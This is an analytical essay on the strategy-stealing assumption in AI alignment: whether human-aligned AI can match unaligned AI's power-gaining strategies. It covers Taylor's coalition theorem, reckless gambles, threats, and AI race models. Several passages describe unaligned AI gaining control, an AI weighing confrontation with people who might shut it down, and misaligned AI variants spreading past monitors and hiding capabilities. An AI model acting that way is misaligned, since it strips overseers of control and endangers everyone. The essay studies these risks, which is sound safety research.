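# Strategies an aligned AI cannot copy: recklessness, threats and the destruction of shared resources

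## The argument that a majority can copy a minority's strategy

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want. It may succeed only in part, so that some powerful AI systems act for people while others pursue long-run goals that people do not share. One hopeful view is that each side's share of control over the future would roughly match the share it starts with. This view assumes that each side can copy whatever the other does to gain money, territory or political power, which researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. Some exceptions to it are strategies that one side could carry out but would refuse because of its values, such as gambling with everyone's survival, threatening to destroy the world, burning through a shared resource, or ruining a habitat that only humans need.

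In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. An unaligned AI is a system with long-run goals that humans do not share; the usual toy example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The humans and the AI systems that act for them form an aligned coalition. Christiano then divides this coalition into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources. If the unaligned AI knows a way to turn its 1% into more, each of the 99 groups can do the same. The hundred competitors differ only in what they will eventually do with their resources, so each should expect to end up with 1% of the total, and the 99 human groups with 99% between them.

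The claim is about expected shares, so it holds both for a peaceful division and for a winner-take-all race among a hundred competitors with equal chances.

### Taylor's theorem

Christiano took the symmetry step from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. That post formalises her earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, where she quotes Christiano's remark that many different values share nearly the same intermediate goals, so one can compare how well agents with different values pursue those goals.

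In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action. A fixed rule then determines each player's share from all the actions and an unknown fact X about the environment. Shares are never negative and add up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping any two players' actions also swaps their shares, so that a player's share depends on what everyone did and not on who the player is. A coalition is a set of players who plan together, and its policy is a probability distribution over their joint actions.

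Taylor's second theorem concerns a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1. Given the other players' policies, such a coalition has a policy that earns it at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever X turns out to be. In Christiano's case, k is 100.

Suppose five of 100 players form an opposing bloc, so that k is 20. The majority splits its 95 members into 19 groups of five, and each group independently draws its joint action from the same distribution that the opposing bloc uses. There are now 20 groups of five with identical policies. By symmetry they all have the same expected share, and since the shares add up to one, none can expect more than a twentieth. The majority gets the rest. If the majority does not divide evenly into groups of the bloc's size, the leftover players may do anything. The equal groups might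 then divide less than the whole, but the opposing bloc still cannot expect more than 1/k.

The argument does not use X. The majority does not have to know which plans the environment favours, because the policy it copies already reflects whatever the minority has worked out about X. The majority also needs no more internal coordination than the minority has. Taylor raises this point because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than a large one can spy on it, which would make a plan shared among 95 players hard to keep secret. The 19 groups do not need a shared secret plan, because each group only has to keep its own plan secret among its five members.

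A minority gets no similar guarantee. In the game from Taylor's first theorem, every player names a number from 1 to k, and the players who named the most popular number split the shares. A coalition with more than half the players picks a number at random, and all its members name it. An outsider matches it with probability 1/k, so for large k the majority takes nearly everything.

Even for them it is weaker than it first looks. A commenter under Taylor's post first read the theorem as a proof that a majority can never lose a symmetric zero-sum game, then withdrew the reading on learning of a counterexample. It needs five players, each of whom picks red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays one dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. If all five pick the same colour, no money changes hands. Suppose two players form a team and always pick one red and one blue. The other three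 can do one of two things:

- All three pick the same colour, say blue. Four players then pay a dollar each to the single red player. The team of two gains four dollars and loses one, and the majority is down three.
- They split, say two blue and one red. Three blue players pay, and the two red players get $1.50 each. The team gains 50 cents, and the majority is down 50 cents.

So three players out of five lose at least 50 cents between them, even if they see the other team's choices first. Copying works for two of them, but the third has to pay for everyone. Adding one to each payoff and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game, in which the majority has 60% of the players but can get at most half the shares. Taylor's theorem guarantees the majority exactly half in this case (k is 2), so nobody can improve the theorem without adding assumptions. In games of the same type with more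 colours, even coalitions of nearly two thirds of the players can get at most half the shares.

How much this matters depends on the size of the minority. In a version with 101 players and 34 colours, a minority of 34 can secure half of everything, about 16 percentage points more than its share of the players. A minority of 3 players in 200 starts with 1.5% and can get at most 1/66, or 1.52%. The gap is therefore negligible if unaligned AI holds a percent or two, but if it holds a third, proportionality can fail badly even when every formal condition is met.

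Taylor's own main worry is what counts as the same action. In the real world, whether an action is good depends on the agent's circumstances, so a plan to mine a particular hill is useless to someone across the ocean. An "action" in the theorem therefore has to mean something like a method for turning one's circumstances into resources. Taylor says it is not obvious how to interpret another agent's behaviour as such a method, and she leaves the problem open.

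### A strategy that exists, without anyone imitating anyone

Christiano extends this reasoning beyond the formal game by assuming that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. He is claiming that such a strategy exists, not advising anyone to watch a rival and repeat its moves. An imitator who did that would always be one move behind, which is enough to lose a race to disable the opponent.

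The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about board games. In noughts and crosses, both players have the same moves available, and an extra mark on the board never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could then make any opening move, disregard it, and play the second player's winning strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

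Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with emphasising two of the failures in his post, asked in the comments what would happen if the unaligned AI had a long-term plan that the aligned AI could not observe or understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the other system had used to find its plan. Dai was not satisfied, and suggested "strategy matching" as a less misleading name. He compared the human user to someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent, who can tell that the opponent is taking the better positions but can do nothing about it without handing every decision to a machine. Christiano thought the aligned AI should look for plans that serve a wide variety of long-term goals, and that users who see rivals gathering more useful resources will want their own AI to gather them too. The two did not reach agreement. Christiano's reply seems reasonable,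 but it depends on users letting their AI choose the means. Users who insist on understanding each step give up some of the parity that the argument assumes.

The argument is about flexible influence, meaning power or wealth whose holders can decide later how to use it, because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Much ordinary resource gathering produces this kind of influence, and Christiano argues that an aligned AI can follow exactly the same plan as an unaligned one, with the money going into a different bank account. An aligned AI can also copy a strategy of favouring allies who share its values, provided those values are at least as common as the rival's. Christiano is less sure about politics, because a parliament with obscure procedural rules might allow manoeuvres that help one set of values and have no counterpart for any other. The remedy would be to keep open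 the option of a different parliament.

The argument rests on a view about what present choices can change. Christiano divides the long-run outcome into two parts: which outcomes are physically achievable, and how much weight each set of values carries in choosing among them. He thinks people today barely affect what is achievable, because it depends mostly on distant stars, and because their decisions shift the date of space colonisation by decades while astronomical events take millions of millennia. He concludes that present choices matter by changing the weights or, he adds in a parenthesis, by causing extinction. When actors differ in how much they mind extinction, that exception is most of the problem.

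Influence is also only a means. Dai pointed out that people use the same name for the claim that humans can capture their share of influence and the larger claim that capturing it would lead to an acceptable future. Christiano's definition covers only the smaller claim, which could be true even if humans kept 99% of everything and wasted it.

### What the assumption does for alignment research

Christiano uses a modest definition of alignment for the AI systems in the aligned coalition. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* he calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, and he compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. An assistant who misunderstands a request, or whose employer wants something foolish, can still be aligned, because the definition covers what the system is trying to do, not whether it finds the right thing to do.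 On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property intent alignment. An AI's principal is the person or body it acts for.

Intent alignment may not be enough in a competitive world, because an unaligned AI can pursue a single goal while an aligned AI serves people who are still working out theirs. But if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, aligned AI only has to be as capable as unaligned AI to keep up. Researchers can then aim for intent-aligned AI at that level of capability, and rely on the majority's share of resources to keep it competitive. Christiano calls these lowered goalposts, and says they are an important part of why he thinks alignment is solvable.

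Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) turned the goal into a property of training procedures that could in principle be measured. It scores a system's power to achieve a given goal by how small a fraction of the best possible actions one would have to pick from at random to do equally well. A system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of actions has 10 bits of optimisation power, since halving the set of actions ten times leaves that fraction. A training procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing if the systems it produces have about the same number of bits for every goal that people might want to give them.

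Hubinger argues that current methods fall short of this because they do better on goals that are easy to measure. His example is an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive asks, but is far better at making Google money than at putting the world in a good state. The executive cares about both, but he might still give the system a great deal of power for the sake of the money, or because competitors with similar systems force him to, and his other values would gradually lose out. Such an AI is intent-aligned but fails Hubinger's test. The opposite problem matters more for recklessness and threats. A training procedure could pass the test perfectly, with equal skill at every goal, and a cautious principal would still decline to use some of the strategies its AI could find.

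The argument is that a majority can hold its position, but it gives no reason to expect that the aligned side will be the majority. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for other researchers, agreed in the same discussion that humans who have solved alignment, hold 99% of resources and do not fight among themselves will probably keep at least that share. But he usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned systems anyway, and in those he expected the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources.

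### Christiano's exceptions and the premises behind them

Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. His verdict is that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it might fail, and his post lists eleven ways. The most important, in his view, is the failure to align AI at all. Four of the others involve strategies that depend on what an actor is willing to do or to lose:

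- Value-sensitive bargaining. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% have no way to copy the threat. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this is, and could imagine it being a big deal.
- Recklessness. An actor who does not care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous methods that cautious actors cannot. He thought this a minor problem, while granting that he could easily be wrong.
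- Human fragility, in the part that concerns plagues and ecosystems. An AI that cares only about paperclips could gain an edge by threatening to wreck the natural systems that keep people alive. Machines depend on elaborate infrastructure of their own, so he noted that the asymmetry might run the other way.
- Other preferences. People want things besides long-run influence. If the AI spends everything on influence and humans spend a tenth of what they have, the AI's 1% competes with 9.9%, and its share of the total rises to about 9%. Scruples about how to acquire resources can have a similar effect.

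Christiano adds at the end that a majority can often just stop a minority from doing something bad, instead of copying its strategy. This is a different argument, and it requires a majority that can act together.

Under that same post Lukas Finnveden sorted the failures by cause, and his grouping helps to show which parts of the copying argument carry the weight. Taylor's reasoning, he observed, requires a zero-sum game, and the real world is not one. He also set apart the failures that arise because humans care about more than gathering influence. Set beside the symmetry condition in Taylor's theorem, these points give three premises:

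- The total is fixed. In a unit-sum game the shares add up to one no matter what anyone does, so nobody can destroy the prize or use it up. Outside the game people can do both, and this is what gives a threat its force. Finnveden adds a quieter effect: small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods, such as keeping the risk of extinction low, and they benefit from the larger groups' contributions all the same.
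- Positions are interchangeable. Symmetry lets any group of five stand in for any other group of five. A group that needs breathable air cannot trade places with one that does not.
- A strategy costs every actor the same. Taylor does not list this as a condition. It comes in with the decision to count expected shares and nothing else. Her calculation has no entry for how a group feels about the means it used, or about the chance of ruin, an outcome that destroys the prize for everyone. Two actors with equal resources, one horrified by a one-in-ten chance of ruin and the other indifferent to it, are the same player as far as the theorem is concerned.

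## When a strategy's price depends on values

In Taylor's calculation, everyone gives up the same amount to use a strategy. Suppose instead that two actors with equal money, skill and position are each considering a plan that would raise their own share of influence by one percentage point but also do some damage. One actor would give up 0.2 points of influence to avoid the damage, so by its own values the plan leaves it 0.8 points ahead. The other would give up three points, so the plan leaves it two points behind. Only the first actor goes through with the plan, and its share grows, although the second was equally able to carry it out.

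Such a plan is a value-dependent strategy. Both actors can carry it out and would gain the same influence from it, but by one actor's values it destroys more than it gains. The damage includes only what the rival would not destroy anyway. If a rival will fell most of a forest whatever anybody else does, a second logger destroys only the trees that would otherwise have stood, so copying the rival may do less damage than it first seems to.

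The requirement that both actors can carry out the plan excludes many of the ways copying fails. Someone with subtle political ideas cannot copy a campaign that works because its ideology is simple. If every capable AI inevitably wanted paperclips, people who wanted anything else could not use "build a capable AI" as a plan, however willing they were. A better method might give these actors what they lack, but a more capable AI would not remove the disadvantage of an actor that could carry out the plan and would refuse to. Christiano uses "cannot" for both situations. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes reckless strategies as ones that "more cautious agents cannot copy", though only their caution stops them.

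*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI deciding whether to confront the humans who might shut it down. The AI's incentive depends on the probability of shutdown, how much it values the future, and the cost it assigns to confrontation. For a perfectly aligned AI, the model makes that cost enormous because the AI's values prohibit harming or disobeying people. Confrontation is still an available action, but the aligned AI never chooses it.

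Most human values can probably be outweighed, so whether an actor would refuse a strategy depends on the stakes. People who would never lie to gain one point of influence might lie to avoid losing all of it. Treating values as almost impossible to outweigh is a simplification that makes a theorem easier to prove.

### Four kinds of price

An AI with 1% of all influence considers a project that would win it another 1% but has a one-in-twenty chance of destroying everything. If it cares only about its own average share, it goes ahead, because that share would rise from 1% to 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%. A human group with 1% considering the same project also cares about the other 98 human groups. Even if the extra 1% came entirely from the AI, the project would reduce the total human share from a certain 99% to an average of 0.95 × 100% = 95%.

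A threat brings influence only when its target believes it. Suppose two towns share a reservoir, and one of them mines the dam and demands most of the water. Nobody it cares about lives below the dam, but the other town has families there. If the demand succeeds, the harm never happens. But the second town can't make the same threat work if everyone knows it would never blow up the dam. For both towns to gain equally, the strategy has to include something that makes the threat believable, such as a trigger that nobody can disconnect.

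A company and a village each run a fishing fleet on the same lake. Either fleet could double its income this year by taking the breeding stock, which would leave no fish afterwards. The company would lose nothing it cares about, because it plans to sell its boats and invest the money elsewhere, but the village expects to eat from the lake for generations and would lose more than it earned.

Two firms bid for a contract, and either could win by lying about its product. Lying may be objectionable in itself, even if it leaves nobody worse off. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) set up a similar choice for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It offered competing AI agents a secret and clearly unfair tool, which they were free to refuse, without changing the aim of the competition. Agents that recognised the harm did not necessarily give up the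 advantage by refusing the tool.

### Whether scruples are a handicap

Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption probably fails if people have strong scruples about how they acquire resources, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects the effect to be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he is not confident.

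Scruples may also help an agent compete. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge argued that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved under harsh competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. On this view, a rule against stealing roughly summarizes what usually works best when other people retaliate. Millidge listed the conditions this needs, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and repeated dealings between agents who remember each other's conduct. He granted that AI systems might not meet them, because gaps in power could become very large or the systems could be clever enough to work out case by case when cheating would benefit them.

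One commenter replied that valuing friendship for its own sake differs from acting like a friend because doing so is useful. An agent that only acts like a friend turns on its allies once the situation changes.

This reply seems right but incomplete. An unscrupulous actor will also be honest when honesty is advantageous, so the scrupulous actor falls behind only when honesty is not advantageous. Millidge's conditions make those cases rarer but don't give the scrupulous actor an advantage. It could gain one if others could tell the two apart. Millidge suggests that AI systems may be able to read one another's code and internal states, in which case a sincere scruple would earn trust that an opportunist could not get by faking one.

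### Two problems that look similar

In a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with values aimed only at winning. He first set aside the worry that humans will be worse workers than AI. A parent who hires a guard does not have to be good at fighting, because the guard does that work for the parent's purposes. People could direct AI labour in the same way.

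He then separated two kinds of alignment tax. The first is technical. Engineers may find it harder to point an AI at what is good than at something easy to measure, such as clicks, and a developer that skips the extra work saves time and money. The second comes from the content of the values, and would remain even if engineers could point an AI at any goal without extra work. Value-dependent strategies belong to the second kind.

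Carlsmith also distinguishes what he calls negative-sum dynamics, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Suppose two countries each spend 10% of their income on weapons and neither gains an edge. If both cut spending to 2%, the balance would stay the same and each would have another 8% of its income to spend on other things. Both want a treaty to make these cuts, but it is hard for each to make sure that the other keeps it. Carlsmith is optimistic about many problems of this kind, partly because better technology may make people and AI systems much better at coordinating.

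If one of the countries instead likes having weapons and regards the 10% as money well spent, it gains nothing from the treaty, even if the two countries trust each other perfectly. Carlsmith compares restraint towards such an actor to cooperating with a program written always to defect. The restraint doesn't change the actor's behaviour, and whoever shows it falls behind.

Mutual restraint fails here, but the cautious side could still offer the rival something in exchange for restraint. In the example at the start of this section, the rival gains a net 0.8 points from its plan and would drop it for anything worth more than that. The cautious actor would give up three points to avoid the damage, so it has good reason to offer one point. The deal prevents the damage, but if the transfer is in influence, the rival still ends up more than 0.8 points ahead of where it began. The deal therefore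 does not restore the proportional shares that the strategy-stealing assumption predicts.

### Hard cases

A paperclip maximiser is less reckless than its reputation suggests. It wants resources to turn into paperclips later, so it dislikes waste and has a reason to avoid ruin. Carlsmith suggests it would also gladly agree not to burn shared resources in a race. It is still unsafe in other ways, because it has no objection in itself to causing human suffering or lying. As the gamble above shows, it also weighs ruin differently from a human group of the same size, because it counts only the loss of its own 1%.

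Carlsmith calls actors with power-maximising values "locusts", because they prize growth and consumption for their own sake. A paperclip maximiser minds using up a shared resource, but a locust sees no loss in burning it to grow faster. Even locusts have a reason to avoid ruin, since an actor that no longer exists cannot grow. Every actor in these examples cares about some losses, so it makes more sense to ask which losses a particular rival ignores than to sort rivals into reckless and careful.

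Carlsmith mentions agents that adopt a cruel or dangerous strategy without thinking about it, and would be appalled if they did. The strategy destroys more than it gains by the values such an agent would hold after reflection, just as it does by its cautious rival's values. The agent is therefore making a mistake, and the strategy is not value-dependent between these two actors. Until somebody corrects the mistake, the effect on shares is the same as if the agent did not mind the loss, and an outsider may be unable to tell which kind of actor it is facing. But argument and evidence can persuade an unreflective actor to want a treaty, while an actor that does not mind the loss can understand every argument and carry on.

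### Whether values favour the worse side

In questions after the talk, an audience member pointed out that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail in either direction, because bad actors also have things they will not sacrifice. Some may refuse to destroy resources or lock in decisions early, so nobody can say who gains without knowing their values.

Carlsmith largely accepted this. He said that talk of failures is a little like cheating, because the speaker chooses the rival. An agent with bad values might have its own prohibitions, or its own frail creatures to protect, and then the asymmetry disappears. He called power maximisers a strange edge case, chosen because they value doing what everyone else hopes to agree not to do. He also saw this as a reason for hope, because whatever process produces competitors may never produce the kind with the advantage.

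He still had some of this worry. He said that moral prohibitions come up often, and that nobody knows whether good people could accept the most competitive political arrangements. If success requires ruthlessness in many areas, good values are at a disadvantage, and we can conclude this without specifying the rival. He later told a questioner that the assumption was never that all value systems compete equally well, and that people should start from their best guess about their own values and look for particular disadvantages.

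Under this answer, there is no general law that worse values win. The remaining claim is that some possible rival would have an advantage, which matters only if such a rival appears and can grow. One is more likely to appear when there are many rivals. If each of ten rivals independently has a 10% chance of being indifferent to some downside of a strategy, there is about a 65% chance that at least one is indifferent. Scruples among the others would not stop that rival from using the strategy.

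Selection could also make indifferent rivals more common than chance would. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share of their resources to humans, though they could keep everything, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Suppose the aligned variants leave 10%, and each round multiplies every variant by the fraction it keeps. A misaligned variant that starts with 1% of the population will make up more than half of it after 44 rounds.

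Sanctions can prevent this. In Mohseni's model, misaligned variants spread if their expected loss from sanctions is smaller than the share of resources that aligned variants give away. The expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of resources that a detected variant loses. With a 50% chance of detection and a 15% penalty, the expected loss is 7.5%, and misaligned variants still spread. Doubling the penalty raises the expected loss to 15%, and they die out. If the monitors come from the AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants multiply, and in this example misaligned variants take over once they exceed a third of the population.

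The result assumes that keeping more resources means spreading faster. Today developers decide which models to copy and which to retire, and customers decide which to pay for. Mohseni counts both kinds of decision as possible sanctions. Carlsmith's hope that the dangerous competitor never appears is therefore reasonable as long as developers and customers can detect misaligned systems and are willing to drop them. Mohseni expects detection to become harder as AI systems grow more capable, because they may have reason to hide what they can do.

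## Recklessness: gambling with what everyone would lose

Recklessness, the eighth failure Christiano lists in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, includes risky commitments as well as risky projects. A state might connect its missiles to an automatic trigger because rivals make concessions to a state that cannot back down. It then collects concessions every year, at some risk each year that a faulty sensor starts a war. A state that dreads the war could install the same trigger, but may decide that the concessions are not worth the risk.

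Recklessness means a willingness to accept a chance of ruin that the other affected parties would refuse. It does not require strange values.

### The largest risk an actor will accept

Suppose an actor holds a share a of all influence and wants its average share to be as large as possible. Such an actor is risk-neutral, which means that it values a gamble at its average payoff. It can take a gamble that destroys everything with probability r and otherwise raises its share to b. Its average share would then be (1 − r) × b, so it accepts when

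(1 − r) × b > a, or equivalently r < 1 − a/b.

| Share now | Share if the gamble succeeds | Accepts any chance of ruin below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% |

An actor with a 1% share and an actor with a 99% share have the same attitude to ruin, since both count it as ending up with nothing. The actor with the small share accepts wild risks because it has little to lose. So an actor can be reckless because it does not mind ruin or because it has little at stake, and any actor can end up with little at stake.

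People usually consider ruin worse than losing their influence, because they would also lose their lives and everyone they care about. If L is this extra loss, measured in the same units as influence, the limit becomes (b − a)/(b + L). For a holder of 1% who could reach 10%, an extra loss worth 90 percentage points lowers the limit from 90% to 9%, and one worth 890 points lowers it to 1%. A small holder can therefore be as cautious as a large one, but only because it cares about things besides its own share.

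In the rule, *a* is the share an actor expects if it does not gamble, which may be less than it has today. A country that has half the world's influence but expects a rival to reduce it to 5% would accept a risk of up to 95% for a chance at everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to their opponent's previous choice, so a taste for risk cannot be the whole explanation. No lives were at stake in the experiment, and people might be more careful if they were.

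### Why the majority cannot copy the gamble

In Christiano's example, 99 human groups and one unaligned AI each hold 1% of all resources. Suppose a project would double the influence of anyone who completes it but has a 1% chance of destroying the world, and the AI goes ahead with it. If all 99 groups copy the AI and the risks are independent, the chance that none of their projects destroys the world is 0.99^99, or about 37%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it "global Russian roulette" when several competing powers each tolerate a risk of losing control of AI.

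If the world survives, everyone has doubled and the human groups still hold 99%, as Taylor's theorem predicts. But the total is no longer fixed, and the human groups' average across survival and ruin is about 36% of the original prize. If they had all refused, the AI would have grown to two parts in 101 and the human average would have been about 97%, so letting the AI gain a percentage point is far better than matching it.

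That comparison treats the 99 groups as a single actor. One group that values only its own share would take the gamble, because doubling its influence is worth a risk of up to about 50%. When ruin is possible, the split in Taylor's proof leaves each group with as little to lose as the minority has.

The 37% also depends on the risks being independent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. The first test settled that question of physics for everyone, so a second country testing the same design would have added none of that particular risk. With this kind of danger, the majority can wait for the reckless actor to go first and then copy it safely, unless being second is already fatal to its position.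 Copying adds risk when every attempt brings a new danger, as when each laboratory can leak its own pathogen or each developer can lose control of its own AI.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. All the teams mind disaster equally. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between zero and one. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

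A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. In the extreme case, where e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose from a disaster unless it would otherwise have won.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε gains ε/µ in its chance of winning, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

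s = µ/(e × n), or total safety if that comes to more than one.

With µ at 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to protect the value of winning. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk, because both then choose total safety.

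Knowing more can make things worse. With µ at 2 and full enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it is more dangerous when a rival is close. However, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own if enmity is low and the teams differ little in skill. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the best of many teams is probably strong enough to take precautions. With µ at 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams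 and 0.5% for five.

Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Once luck plays a part, publishing capabilities usually makes the race safer than keeping them private, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Publication is worse only when even a small lead almost guarantees a win, so the 2013 model's warning about information applies in far fewer cases than it seems to. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when a trailing state will deploy a technology before making it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

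Armstrong's teams all have an equal chance of winning, so none loses ground because of its values, and a disaster is a loss for all of them. The model can also be applied to a case Armstrong and colleagues did not study, in which one team does not mind disaster. In the top row of the table, both teams choose total safety. If one of them is replaced by a team that only wants to be first and takes no precautions, the careful team's best reply is to lower its own safety to two thirds. It then wins 22% of races, and about 85% of all races end in disaster. The careful team could win half the time by dropping its precautions, but those wins would be worthless to it.

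### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) derives that actors racing for one decisive prize do not slow down as the possible disaster gets worse. If the leader's AI goes wrong, the follower suffers the same loss, so the loss cancels out when an actor compares leading with following.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI is safe with probability 50%, each side loses 100 in a ruin, and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is better than following whenever the prize exceeds 20, because half of the prize then covers the cost of deployment. Leading is better than nobody deploying only if the prize exceeds 120. For prizes between 20 and 120, each side rushes to deploy even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If each side would lose 1,000 in a ruin, the top of the range rises to 1,020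 and the bottom stays at 20.

Caring about ruin can even make an actor deploy sooner. If it believes that its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, going first reduces its expected loss by 10. That is enough to cover the entire cost of deployment, so it would deploy for any prize, however small.

All this assumes that a rival will deploy if you do not. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which holding back preserves the peace and the prospect of a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. The difference depends on whether restraint lowers the risk of disaster or only changes who causes it.

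In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), restraint does lower the hazard. Two firms can see each other's actions and change speed at any time. The hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, so a leader that pauses gives safety time to catch up. At low hazard, the firms race. At intermediate hazard, racing and careful pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. At high hazard, only pacing is an equilibrium.

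Whether racing is worthwhile also depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If two equal rivals both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. Even a racer certain to beat a paused rival can expect only 0.85, if catastrophe counts as zero, so when W is below 0.3 it does worse than if both had paused. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is against the racer's own interest in practice as well, partly because its benefits may be smaller than they look and partly because it provokes opponents into racing.

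Even actors who would all prefer to stop need some confidence in each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond a definite point. But both may race until disaster is certain if the news travels too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops. An AI indifferent to ruin would be such a type. Even if no such AI existed, ordinary competitors could do damage by racing on because they thought their rival was likely enough to be one.

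Coordination could make a large difference. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. The racing speed and the 75% are assumptions borrowed from a scenario, so the result is not a forecast. The calculation is more informative about what causes the difference. The contest for first place accounts for about 65% of it, averaged over the order in which the calculation removes the two causes, and the rest arises because each lab ignores the part of the hazard that falls on the other two. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow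 only part of the way.

### Accidents and deliberate destruction

Christiano argues that recklessness is probably no big deal because it is easier to destroy the world deliberately than by accident. His argument seems to need two premises. One is that any technology that could end the world by accident would let somebody end it on purpose, sooner or with less effort. The other is that whatever protects the world from deliberate destruction also protects it from accidents, or at least leaves them as a minor addition to a danger that people have to manage anyway. He adds that the comparison depends on technology.

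The premise about ease is plausible for dangers that people understand. Anyone who knows how a pathogen might escape from a laboratory could also release it on purpose. The premise is much less plausible for dangers nobody has identified. If Teller had been right about the atmosphere, the physicists could have destroyed the world by accident before anyone knew how to do it on purpose. AI may pose the same problem, since a developer can lose control of a system without knowing in advance which design was dangerous.

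Deliberate destruction can also be less common than accidental destruction even when it is easier. Suppose that one actor in 10,000 would destroy the world on purpose, while each of the others runs a 0.1% risk of doing so by accident. Accidents would then be about ten times as common as deliberate attempts, even if every attempt succeeded. Pathogens fit this pattern to some extent. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an anthrax outbreak caused by a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and genetic evidence that the influenza epidemic of 1977–1978 probably came from a research laboratory. They also report the argument that states have rarely used biological weapons because they fear infecting themselves, though that fear did not prevent these leaks.

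Some protections against deliberate attacks also work against accidents. A vaccine helps whether a disease was released on purpose or by mistake. Threats of retaliation help less with accidents, because a laboratory that expects no accident sees no reason to fear retaliation, and buying off a would-be attacker does not make its experiments any safer. So Christiano's reply is strongest where people understand the dangers and have good physical defences, and weakest where many actors profit from exploring the unknown and peace depends on deterrence. Frontier AI development looks closer to the second situation, where "no big deal" seems too confident. Even if the reply holds, it mostly replaces the problem of recklessness with the problem of threats, since an actor that can easily destroy the world can also threaten to.

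### Whether an AI with long-run goals would gamble

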